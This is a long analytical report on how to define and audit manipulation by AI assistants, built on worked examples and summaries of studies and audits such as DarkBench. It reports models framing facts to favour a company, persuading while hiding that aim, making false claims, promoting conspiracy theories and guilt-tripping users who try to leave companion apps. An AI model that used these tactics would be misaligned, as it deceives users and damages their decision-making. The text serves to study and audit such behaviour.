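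Consent can be implicit. Cohen describes two people who realise early in a date that they aren't a match. To avoid an embarrassing silence, they explain abstract ideas to each other without arguing very carefully, and each goes home with a couple of new beliefs based on bad reasons. Cohen thinks neither has manipulated the other, because both implicitly accepted this side effect of keeping the conversation going.

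Blumenthal-Barby also gives weight to what people can reasonably expect from a relationship. She thinks most people would not object to a shop that displays its expensive goods prominently, or to a woman who buys her tool-loving husband a new lawn mower so that he will mow the lawn. They might well object to a doctor who wants a high-risk patient to take a preventive drug and tells her how her chance of breast cancer compares with most women's, knowing that the comparison will influence her more than the plain figure. People expect doctors, but not shops, to support their own decision-making.

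It is less clear what people should expect from an AI assistant. Marta may think of hers as a financial adviser, while the company that runs it thinks of it as a shop display. And if every savings assistant pushed its own company's funds, users would come to expect it, but that wouldn't make the practice any better. So a standard would do better to state what each kind of assistant owes its users than to rely on what users have come to expect.

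Consent to one kind of influence doesn't cover every other kind. Marta asked for a pep talk, but she didn't agree to let the assistant tell her falsely that her boss has already approved the raise. Agreeing on a goal is also different from agreeing on the means. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away helps her keep to her own decision and may be right to do it, though another way of helping would have been better.

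Consent also can't justify the teacher's story, because Marta never asked the assistant to frighten her. Many of the most valuable warnings go to people who don't yet know they need one.

### Emotions that fit the facts

A defender of process tests could say that these warnings are rational. Fear is often a reasonable response to danger, and a person who knows that something could kill them but feels nothing has arguably not fully understood the danger. On this view, emotional appeals can give people reasons, but the defender still has to say which appeals do so.

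One answer comes from Noggle's standard that an emotion should fit the situation. By that standard, an assistant may frighten people only as much as the facts warrant.

Suppose Tom has taken oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, and can't sleep. He tells an assistant that he is about to take some of his partner's diazepam, a sedative. Together, the drugs can slow a person's breathing until it stops. The assistant could write that the combination "may cause respiratory depression", which Tom might skim past. Or it could write, "Please don't take it. You could stop breathing in your sleep, and you wouldn't wake up to call for help." The second message is clearer and also meant to scare him.

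A flat ban on fear appeals would forbid the second message. If the ban covered everything that frightens people, it would also forbid the first, at least for readers who know what respiratory depression is. If it covered only wording chosen to frighten, the assistant would have to use the duller sentence even though Tom's life may depend on his paying attention.

The rule that fear must fit the facts allows the second message, because the danger is real and serious and comes from what Tom is about to do. The table compares the two rules on this message and some variations.

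| What the assistant does | Flat ban on fear appeals | Fear must fit the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the real danger vividly | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Uses the same words about two medicines that are safe together | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Says that one tablet is certain to kill him | Forbidden | Allowed, if it leaves him as afraid as he should be |
| Says soothingly that plenty of people take both | Allowed | Forbidden |
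| Goes on describing suffocation after he has put the tablets away | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The flat ban does worst on the soothing message. Doctors do sometimes prescribe both drugs to the same patient, so the statement may be true, and nothing about it is frightening. But it leaves Tom calmer than he should be.

The exaggeration shows that a rule about emotions isn't enough. If Tom takes the danger too lightly, a false claim that one tablet will certainly kill him might make him as afraid as he should be. Under Noggle's full account, the claim is still manipulative because the belief it gives him is false, even if saving Tom's life would justify the lie.

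The rule is hard to apply precisely. Nobody has a scale for how much more frightened Tom should be of a 1 in 100 chance of death than of a 1 in 10,000 chance. The right message also depends on how he already feels, which the assistant can judge only from what he types. He may need a shock if he is joking about the tablets, or a calm instruction if he is close to panic. An auditor can look up whether two drugs are dangerous together, but can't establish that Tom was slightly too scared.

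A more practical version would regulate what the assistant tells Tom rather than how much fear it causes. A frightening message would have to make true statements about a danger relevant to his decision, without overstating how likely it is. The assistant would also have to mention any serious danger it knew about, which would rule out the soothing message. An auditor could check most of this from the conversation and a medical reference. The standard would need a separate limit on repetition to catch the assistant that keeps talking about suffocation after Tom has put the tablets away.

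Someone can appeal to a fear that fits the facts and still have a bad motive. Blumenthal-Barby imagines two doctors who show their patients the same vivid video of what might happen without surgery. The first thinks the video will help the patient appreciate the consequences. The second thinks the patient is an idiot who can't follow reasons and will respond only to fear. She thinks the second doctor acts wrongly because the patient senses the contempt, which damages the relationship. A rule based only on the message would treat the two doctors alike. That gap is probably acceptable for an assistant, because Tom needs the warning in either case.

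## Can influence made only of facts and arguments still be objectionable?

A rule that allowed any true and relevant statement would let an assistant give Tom the warning he needs, but it would also let a savings assistant mislead Marta using only true statements.

### Three facts out of six

Suppose six facts bear on Marta's choice. Three favor the locked fund:

- It pays 5% a year, while the open fund pays 3%.
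- Over five years, it turns £10,000 into about £12,760, compared with about £11,590 in the open fund.
- Nine out of ten of its savers stay for the full five years.

The other three count against it:

- It keeps 6% of the balance if a saver withdraws within five years.
- Someone who puts in £10,000 and leaves after a year gets back £9,870.
- The open fund never charges for withdrawals.

The assistant tells Marta only the first three. She can check each of them, and each is a good reason to choose the locked fund. But she would naturally conclude that the locked fund pays more however long she stays, which is false.

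| Marta withdraws after | Open fund | Locked fund, as she would expect | Locked fund, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | £10,300 | £10,500 | £9,870 |
| 3 years | £10,930 | £11,580 | £10,880 |
| 4 years | £11,260 | £12,160 | £11,430 |
| 5 years | £11,590 | £12,760 | £12,760 |

The locked fund is the worse choice for anyone who leaves within about the first three years.

Only some process tests would catch this. An auditor who searched the conversation for guilt trips, threats and invented deadlines would find none. On the trickery account, the assistant has manipulated Marta if it left out the penalty to give her a false belief. But omission alone can't count as manipulation, because every message leaves something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that even accurate nutrition labels may subtly lead shoppers to choose food for health rather than taste.

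*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested how AI models handle a choice like the savings assistant's. It used 160 scenarios in fields such as finance and healthcare, each with three facts for a decision and three against. Twelve model configurations summarized the facts twice, once neutrally and once in the role of someone whose institution wanted a particular result, such as more customers. The instructions for the second summary stated the goal but not how to achieve it.

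The models rarely dropped inconvenient facts. Even in the worst case, a small Llama model, the tilt amounted to about one fact per eleven scenarios. More often, the models put favorable facts earlier and chose wording that favored the institution, as calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900" would. For GPT-5.4, the change in wording was equivalent to changing about a fifth of mentions from neutral to favorable.

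This is only partly reassuring. A model summarizing six facts has little need to leave any out. A real financial assistant has to choose from hundreds, so it has many more chances to omit something important.

### Good reasons and bad motives

Now suppose the assistant gives Marta all six facts in neutral language and argues soundly that the locked fund suits her plans. It does this only because the fund pays the assistant's developer a commission. If the open fund paid the commission instead, the assistant would look for the best arguments for that one.

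The unrelated motive makes this manipulation on Gorin's definition, even though Marta reasons well. The fault is in how the assistant chose which conclusion to argue for. The political theorist Keith Dowding, also discussed in the encyclopedia, instead holds that fair persuasion requires people not to appeal to reasons they don't accept themselves. An assistant that accepted its own arguments for the locked fund would meet that condition, with or without a commission.

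Gorin's view seems right about the assistant but too strict as a general rule. Barristers argue for whoever hires them, and few people would call them manipulative for this alone, because everyone in the courtroom knows about the arrangement. Much of the objection to the assistant is that Marta doesn't know about the commission. Requiring the assistant to disclose it would deal with most of the problem.

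In *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014), George Tsai argues that giving people reasons can be objectionable even when the motive is kind, because it can express distrust in their ability to gather or weigh evidence and can intrude on their own thinking. Suppose Marta says she wants to compare the funds herself, but the assistant expects her to get the sums wrong and immediately sends her a full comparison. Everything in it is true and meant to help her, but she has lost the chance to work it out.

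Her complaint would be reasonable, but it is about interference rather than manipulation. It also has limits, since nobody would want an assistant to wait while Tom worked out for himself what diazepam does. When nothing urgent is at stake, an assistant could offer the comparison and let Marta decide whether to read it.

### The insurer's reminder

Motives are even harder to judge when the message is a single sentence. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, an AI agent prompts someone to stand up, and it may be doing so for the person's health or mainly to satisfy an insurer's rules.

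Suppose both agents truthfully say, "You've been sitting for two hours, and it would do you good to stand up." An auditor who reads only the message has to treat the two agents alike. Measuring the result doesn't help either, because the person stands up and benefits equally in both cases.

The agents would behave differently if the person had sprained an ankle and needed to rest it. An agent concerned with their health would stop sending the prompt, while one that served only the insurer's rule would continue. An auditor could therefore tell them apart by testing situations in which the insurer's interests conflict with the person's, but not by examining one conversation in which those interests coincide.

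What the person knows also matters. If the agent said that the insurer gives a discount for standing up every two hours, the person could decide whether the discount was worth the trouble.

There is experimental evidence that people respond to information about a chatbot's instructions. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. The chatbot was instructed to persuade them with facts and evidence and not to reveal that aim. Among participants who received no notice about the chatbot, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. Showing a second group a label saying that the content was AI-generated made no meaningful difference. Among participants who saw both the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, support rose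 by only 6.3 points.

The chatbot had no information about which group a person was in, so it behaved the same way with every group. But people who had seen the instructions rated the conversation as more manipulative. The label probably failed because people learned nothing new from it. At least 98% of each group knew they had been talking to an AI chatbot.

The notice revealed the chatbot's purpose, its method and its orders to hide that purpose all at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Learning that a chatbot has orders to hide something would make most people suspicious. Disclosure also depends on the company honestly reporting the chatbot's instructions, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such notices to be binding and open to audit.

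### The large persuasion experiments

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants talked to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

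The models received one of eight instructions at random. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values, or to present facts and evidence. The instruction to use facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic one. Appeals to moral values did worse than the basic instruction. Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added less than half a point.

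Conversations under the more successful instructions also contained more checkable claims. On average, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

Many of these claims were false. The researchers used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

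The false claims may have been a side effect. David Rand, who worked on the study, suggests in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of good ones. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

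Rand was also a senior author of Lin and colleagues' study of voters in three countries, which *Nature* published at the same time. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the American part, in which 2,306 people talked before the 2024 election to a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The chatbot had instructions to be respectful and stick to facts, and participants knew it would try to persuade them.

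*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while a chatbot for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) adds that the researchers analysed 27 strategies and found that supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success. About a third of the effect in the American experiment remained a month later. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate ones.

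Rauchfleisch and Jungherr later reproduced the main pattern, using the chatbot instructions and 60 of the issues from the *Science* study. They chose issues on which persuasion had worked well, so their 12.6-point effect is probably larger than the effect for political issues in general.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders over 18,978 conversations. The models beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics and researched them in advance. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited one model to human typing speed and messages of about 50 words, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

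The models' effect faded over time, dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months among people who answered a follow-up survey. One conversation may therefore matter little in the long run, but many people talk to the same assistant every day.

### Why this is a problem for process tests

A chatbot can move someone's opinion by 10 points without using threats, guilt trips or false deadlines. A process test that checks only for such tactics would not flag it.

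Large changes in belief aren't objectionable in themselves, since good teachers produce them too. Waldron mentions another study in which chatbots' arguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Defenders of process tests should worry about how little accuracy seems to matter. Across 13 groups of conversations in the 2026 study, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims for only 75%. People also had great trouble noticing the inaccurate claims. The share of false claims they heard had almost no relation to whether they felt the other side had lied or made things up.

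Rational persuasion is supposed to give people reasons they can examine and reject. Someone who receives 37 claims in about a quarter of an hour can reject any of them but doesn't have time to examine most.

Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible explanations for why more claims persuade more people, and their data can't show which is right. Each claim might add a little weight. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, whatever the arguments are. The first two are close to ordinary reasoning. If the third is right, the influence is nonrational, even though it consists only of facts and arguments.

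Slowing the chatbot down would not solve the problem. When slowed to human speed, it was still about as persuasive as the coached debaters, who moved opinions by 9.7 points. Most users would also dislike an assistant that took a minute and a half to write 50 words.

### What it costs to require truth and completeness

A defender of process tests can reply that a good one already covers the worst of these cases. False claims and selections of facts that hide a penalty damage a person's reasoning as surely as a false deadline does. On this view, a process test that looks only for emotional tactics and threats is too narrow.

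This is a good reply to the three-fact sales pitch and to the inaccurate chatbots. It doesn't cover the insurer's truthful reminder or the sound argument made for a commission. Those cases would need a separate rule about disclosing whose interests the assistant serves. It also gives auditors much more work, because they have to judge whether the assistant's claims are true and whether it left out anything important.

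Checking truth on this scale looks feasible. In the *Science* study, the automated accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Errors would still matter if a company faced a fine, especially for political claims that experts dispute.

Completeness is harder to check. Giannouris and colleagues could measure it because they had decided in advance which six facts mattered. Even then, whether a fact counted for or against a decision depended on the person's circumstances. The 6% penalty is crucial if Marta might need her money soon but otherwise almost irrelevant. An auditor therefore needs some idea of her plans and interests to judge whether the assistant left out too much, although a process test was supposed to avoid judging what is good for her.

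Even trained judges may disagree about what is misleading. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) studied human and AI persuaders who tried to get people to choose particular answers, including wrong ones. Judges who labelled the persuaders' statements agreed less about which were misleading than about any other category. Their agreement on misleading statements was 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

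In the same study, only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements but no false ones, so an auditor checking for falsehoods would have flagged nearly all the misleading conversations. This may not hold in other settings. Someone defending a wrong answer soon needs to say something false, but a company selling a real savings fund can mislead people for years with true statements about its interest rate.

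For a product like that, a regulator could list the facts that every assistant must mention, such as the rates, the penalty and any commission. An auditor would then only need to check the conversation against the list. Nobody could write such a list for immigration policy, so an auditor might instead use the method from *JANUS* and compare a model's answer under a company's instructions with the same model's neutral summary of the issue. This would show how far the instructions had shifted the account, but would miss any important fact that the neutral summary also left out.

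## Where does an outcome test give the wrong verdict?

An outcome test wrongly permits some manipulation because it leaves nobody worse off, and wrongly forbids some honest influence that has a bad result for someone. Its advantage is that auditors would only have to look at what happened to the user, instead of checking every claim and omission.

### Manipulation that helps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that is difficult for outcome tests. Tonya is tempted to go back to an abusive partner, and her friend Irving uses an unspecified tactic to keep her away. Suppose he tells her, falsely, that her partner has already moved someone else in. She stays away, and a year later she is safe and glad that she didn't return. She wasn't harmed and she approves of the result, so by both the harm test and the endorsement test, Irving hasn't manipulated her.

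Cases like this help explain why few if any philosophers think that manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it harms the person. Similarly, people who object that a nudge is manipulative usually know that its designers want to help, so showing that it does help doesn't settle the argument. Harm does still make manipulation worse.

A supporter of outcome tests can reasonably reply that Irving did the right thing. A design standard has to specify what a model may do, and under a rule that forbade his lie, Tonya might have gone back to her abuser. If the lie was acceptable all things considered, a test that permits it seems to give the right verdict.

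The reply works only if the lie's justification leaves nothing wrong with it. Philosophers call an act *pro tanto* wrong if there is always some reason against it, even when stronger reasons favor it. They call it *prima facie* wrong if there is only a presumption against it, which can disappear. Marcia Baron combines the two ideas. She holds that the presumption against manipulation sometimes disappears, but where it holds, the manipulation remains wrong to some degree even if something else outweighs it.

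We can test which description fits Irving by giving him an alternative. Suppose he could have kept Tonya away just as surely by reading her the list of reasons she wrote down when she decided to leave. If there was nothing wrong with the lie, it wouldn't matter which method he used. But most people would probably think he should have read her the list. An outcome test can't explain why, because both methods lead to the same result.

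The list still seems better even if Tonya will never find out about the lie, though it is harder to be confident about such an artificial case. So the risk that she might discover the lie and stop trusting a friend she needs, which an outcome test could count as a harm, doesn't seem to be the only reason the list is better. Two other explanations don't depend on Tonya being worse off. Massimo Renzo's, as the encyclopedia reports it, is that Irving makes Tonya's happiness his goal without treating her as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. Sophie Gibert would look instead for an independent right that he infringed, such as a right not to be lied to by a friend.

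So the reply shows that a ban on manipulation may need exceptions, but Irving's lie could still be manipulation. If helpful lies aren't manipulation, an assistant may tell one whenever it expects a good result, but if they are manipulation that an emergency can excuse, it has to look for an honest method first. An assistant would usually have an honest method available, and it would often know less than Irving does, since it may have heard only one side of the story.

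### Attempts that fail and harms that are small

Suppose the assistant tells Marta that the locked fund closes at midnight, but she checks the website and sees that it doesn't. She picks the open fund, as she would have done anyway, so the assistant passes a test of actual effects.

This is correct in one sense, because the assistant only tried to manipulate her. But several philosophers, including Noggle in 1996, define manipulation as an attempt. A more practical reason for a design standard to count attempts is that the same assistant will try the same lie on customers who don't check. A test of actual effects could pass one company and fail another with an identical assistant, just because the second company's customers were more trusting.

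Even successful manipulation can pass an outcome test if it does little harm to each person. Suppose a false countdown costs an app's 2 million customers an average of 50p each. Together they lose £1 million, but no one loses enough to complain. A test that requires significant harm to each person would miss this.

Adding up the losses doesn't solve this problem, because small losses from harmless features can also produce a large total. If the assistant begins each answer with a polite sentence that takes two seconds to read, 2 million customers lose more than 1,100 hours between them. That may be a good reason to cut the sentence, but it doesn't make the sentence manipulative. The countdown is different because it is false and hurries people, and both of those are facts about process.

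Other harms don't fall on particular people. According to the encyclopedia, systematic political manipulation may weaken democratic institutions. A chatbot could slightly mislead a million voters and change the result of an election without leaving any of them noticeably worse off.

### Unwelcome truths and bad luck

Suppose Marta shows the assistant her plan to open a café, and the assistant points out that the rent would be more than her expected income. She gives up an idea she has loved for years and is miserable for months. If her welfare depends on how she feels, the assistant has harmed her.

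A broader measure would also count the money she didn't lose, but not every unwelcome truth has a benefit like that. Someone might ask whether doctors could have caught their father's cancer sooner. The answer may be yes, and hearing it may only cause them pain. An outcome test would favor a comforting lie, or at least an evasive answer. The person may well want the truth anyway, and an assistant that hid it would be treating them much as Irving treated Tonya.

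Sound advice can also fail an outcome test because of bad luck, as it did when Marta lost her job and had to pay the penalty. Philosophers call this moral luck, where people judge the same conduct differently because of something the person couldn't control. The usual example is two equally careless drivers, only one of whom hits a child. It is debatable whether the unlucky driver deserves more blame. The case for blaming the assistant is weaker because, unlike both drivers, it did nothing wrong.

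Luck matters less when an auditor looks at thousands of savers instead of one. If each saver has a 10% chance of withdrawing early, about 10% usually will, and the average result will be close to what the assistant should have expected. A large sample doesn't help when the same misfortune affects many savers at once. A recession could force many of them to withdraw in the same year, and good advice would then look bad across the whole sample.

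### Changing people who didn't want to change

Education causes trouble for the endorsement test in particular. A student who grew up believing that wives should obey their husbands might take a history course, read the arguments on both sides and change his mind. At 18 he would have been appalled to know this would happen, so the course counts as manipulative if the test uses his earlier judgment. It doesn't if the test uses his later judgment, but an indoctrinated person might also approve of the indoctrination, since influence can make people approve of it.

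In the experiments reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some participants then had a three-round conversation, averaging about eight minutes, in which GPT-4 Turbo tried to talk them out of the belief. Others discussed an unrelated topic with the model. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.

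The original paper reported two experiments with 2,190 believers in total. On a 100-point scale, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers contacted these participants again after ten days and two months, and found no significant change in the effect.

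*Science* later published an expression of concern about the paper, Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. It reports that the researchers found they had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had put extra rows in the public data. The researchers released a corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, in September 2026. Its main analyses include 2,044 people and show the same central results. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

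Some of these people might well have refused an offer to change their minds. The effect was smaller among those who rated the theory as most important to their worldview, but even their belief fell by about 6 points more than the control group's. An endorsement test that required people's approval beforehand could therefore class the conversations as manipulative. That would be a strange verdict if the conversations worked by giving people good evidence.

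Facts and counterarguments seem to account for most of the effect. *Just the Facts* (2026), a follow-up with 1,297 people, varied what the model did. When the model supplied facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade, belief still fell by 11.6 points, about as much as in the standard conversation. When it tried to persuade without using evidence or reasoned counterarguments, the effect was about 7 points smaller. The 2025 version also reports that the conversations still reduced belief when participants knew that the AI aimed to change their minds, so hidden influence can't be the main explanation.

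These conversations were mostly about facts, but changing a factual belief can also change what someone cares about. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that similar conversations also improved attitudes towards Jews among people who had viewed them unfavorably. Some of those people would presumably have rejected that change in advance, but that is not a good reason to call it manipulation.

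### The same method in the other direction

Models can also talk people into believing conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

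| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o with its safeguards removed** | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| **Standard GPT-4o** | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| **Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments** | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| **Grok 4** | +20.9 | −18.5 |

A fifth model, GPT-5.2, mostly ignored the instruction to promote the theories and argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points.

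A test that measured only how far people's beliefs moved would score the two columns about the same. A test that asked people what they thought of the conversation could do worse. In the first experiment, participants rated the model that promoted the theory as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger. The researchers suggest that people found it less adversarial because it agreed with something they already half believed. This is another way a test based on users' reactions would penalise unwelcome truths.

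An outcome test can separate the columns if it counts accurate beliefs among people's interests. Talking someone out of a false theory then counts as a benefit and talking them into it as a harm. This repair is reasonable for questions of fact, although it wouldn't help with the student's views on marriage. But the test would then also permit lying to people to give them accurate beliefs.

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Belief fell by about 7 points among those who knew it was an AI, and by nearly twice as much among those told they were talking to a person, such as a journalist. If all that matters is how accurate people's beliefs become, the chatbot should pretend to be a journalist. The advantage may not be general, since Boissin, Costello and colleagues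 (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found no significant difference between calling the chatbot an AI and calling it an expert. But whether the lie is manipulative shouldn't depend on how well it works.

The timing of the measurement can also hide a deception. In the first of the 2026 experiments, a model made false claims to people while promoting their theories, then corrected those claims afterward. The correction lowered people's belief in the theories by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it was before the experiment. Someone who compared only the first and last ratings would conclude that the model had left people better informed, and wouldn't know that it had lied to them.

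### Can the outcome test be repaired?

The three main ways to repair an outcome test are to judge expected effects instead of actual ones, to ignore harms below a threshold, and to exempt changes that people make for good reasons. The table shows whether each repair would correct the mistakes above.

| Mistake | Expected effects | Harm threshold | Good-reasons exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permits Irving's helpful lie** | No | No | No |
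| **Permits a failed lie** | Usually | No | No |
| **Permits small harms to many people** | No | No, and may cause it | No |
| **Forbids an unwelcome truth** | No, if the distress was predictable | Only if the distress is mild | Yes |
| **Forbids sound advice after bad luck** | Yes | Only if the loss is small | Yes |
| **Forbids a change of mind based on evidence** | No | No | Yes |

Judging by expected effects instead of actual ones deals well with luck. The honest recommendation passes even if Marta loses her job, and the false deadline fails even if she checks the website, as long as the lie was likely to hurt savers like her. But Irving could reasonably expect his lie to Tonya to help her, so using expected effects gives him a better defence than he had before.

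Setting a minimum loss filters out trivial complaints, but it doesn't separate losses by their cause. With a £500 minimum, an outcome test would correctly pass the sound advice that cost Marta £430, but it would also pass a false deadline that cost her the same amount.

The exemption for good reasons corrects all three cases in which the test forbids too much, but nobody can apply it by looking only at outcomes. For example, two people might both be 80% confident that the moon landing was fake, and both drop to 40% after talking to different chatbots. One chatbot presented sound evidence, while the other claimed to be a retired NASA engineer and invented its evidence. If the two people are otherwise equally well off and equally pleased, a test of harm or endorsement gives both conversations the same verdict. The exemption covers only the first conversation because it depends on how the chatbot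 changed the person's mind, which is what a process test examines.

The second person also has false beliefs about the engineer and the evidence, but an outcome test that counted those as harms would again be checking much of what a process test checks.

The exemption also brings back the process test's difficulties. GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points even when its instructions allowed only accurate arguments, and fewer than 6% of the checked claims it made for the theories were clearly false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues think it did this partly by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. So an auditor couldn't tell whether people had changed their minds for good reasons just by checking whether each claim was true.

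*Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. A model corrected the claims in conversations tailored either to information or to the person's values, and both kinds reduced belief about equally. Both included fact-checking, so the values-based conversations may have given people good reasons to change their minds. To decide whether those conversations qualified for the exemption, an auditor would have to judge whether the appeal to values helped people appreciate the evidence or distracted them from it.

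## Can auditors check for a list of forbidden techniques?

An auditor who can't tell whether an appeal to someone's values helped that person think could look for specific tactics instead, such as guilt trips, threats or invented deadlines. A tactic that an auditor can recognise and count is called a manipulative cue. A model's propensity to manipulate is how often it produces these cues under stated conditions.

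Suppose a regulator audits Marta's savings assistant in this way. The audit has five steps:

1. *Write a taxonomy.* The regulator lists the cues to look for, including false urgency.
2. *Define each cue and give examples.* False urgency might mean stating or implying a deadline that doesn't exist. The lie about midnight counts, but a reminder that the tax year is ending doesn't.
3. *Collect conversations.* These can be real ones, or tests in which people or other models play the savers.
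4. *Label them.* People or a model mark which cues each reply contains. At least two labellers should read some of the same replies, to show whether the definitions are clear.
5. *Report the rates.* If 12 of 400 replies contain false urgency, the rate is 3%. The regulator should also publish the instructions the assistant was following, because an assistant told to sell may behave very differently from one told to help.

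### Choosing the cues

El-Sayed and colleagues drew up a taxonomy from a literature review and workshops with academics in fields such as philosophy, linguistics and economics. They class AI output as manipulative if it exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in a way that is likely to influence users and damage their decision-making. The taxonomy has six mechanisms of persuasion, divided into 37 model features. The table gives their ranking of the mechanisms by risk, with invented examples from Marta's assistant.

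| Mechanism | Some of its features | Risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deception and lack of transparency** | Fake expertise, misrepresented identity | Higher | It claims to be a qualified financial adviser. |
| **Manipulative strategies** | Gaslighting, threats, fearmongering, social pressure | Higher | It says her friends would think her a fool for choosing the open fund. |
| **Anthropomorphism** | A human name, saying "I", simulated feelings | Intermediate | It says it has been worrying about her savings. |
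| **Trust and rapport** | Politeness, flattery, shared interests | Intermediate | It says it loves hiking too. |
| **Alteration of choice environment** | Defaults, decoys, cherry-picking | Intermediate | It adds a third, terrible fund to make the locked one look good. |
| **Personalisation** | Remembering details, adapting to personality | Lower | It mentions the flat she is saving for. |

The ranking concerns damage to a person's thinking, whatever the result. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that deception always does this damage. They put personalisation last because choosing reasons that matter to a particular person can be part of rational persuasion. But personalisation can also make other techniques more effective, as when a model aims frightening messages at anxious people. They call the order "not an exact science" and the list only a starting point.

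Auditors can't use the whole taxonomy as a list of forbidden techniques, because it includes politeness and the word "I". The higher-risk mechanisms are better candidates, because gaslighting and fake qualifications are rarely innocent. Even these mechanisms depend on context. Social pressure, as El-Sayed and colleagues describe it, can include telling people what most others do. If nine out of ten savers really stay in the locked fund for five years, Marta may want to know that. Fear can also be the right response to a dangerous mix of medicines. So auditors can often use a cue to decide where to look, but someone still has to judge whether it damaged the person's thinking.

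### Three audits

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen et al., 2025) tested 14 models for six "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that steer users against their own intentions. The researchers used 660 prompts, some written by hand and the rest generated by language models. In one, a lonely user asks the chatbot to be a friend, which tests whether it fosters a friendship in order to keep the user. Three of the tested models judged all 9,240 replies, including their own.

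On average, 48% of replies showed the dark pattern the prompt tested for. The rates ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, all of which are now old models. The most common pattern was "sneaking", in which a model changes the meaning of a text it was only supposed to rephrase.

The researchers designed the prompts to provoke dark patterns, so these figures don't show how often ordinary users meet them. One of the six categories, which counts as much as any other towards the average, is also a poor fit for measuring manipulation. It covers harmful requests, such as writing an essay in favor of starvation diets, and a model that complies isn't manipulating the person who asked.

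*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how companion apps reply when a user tries to leave. It looked for six tactics, including pressing the user to respond and ignoring the goodbye. Across five apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used at least one tactic, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. A sixth app, Flourish, used none, so apps can evidently avoid these tactics.

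Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, counted any attempt to persuade, whether or not it worked. They instructed models to argue for 600 statements, from harmless facts to incitements to murder, against a simulated user who disagreed. A judge model sorted the replies into attempts and non-attempts, and a separate check identified refusals. GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of 100 clearly harmful topics, though it refused every direct request for help with the same acts.

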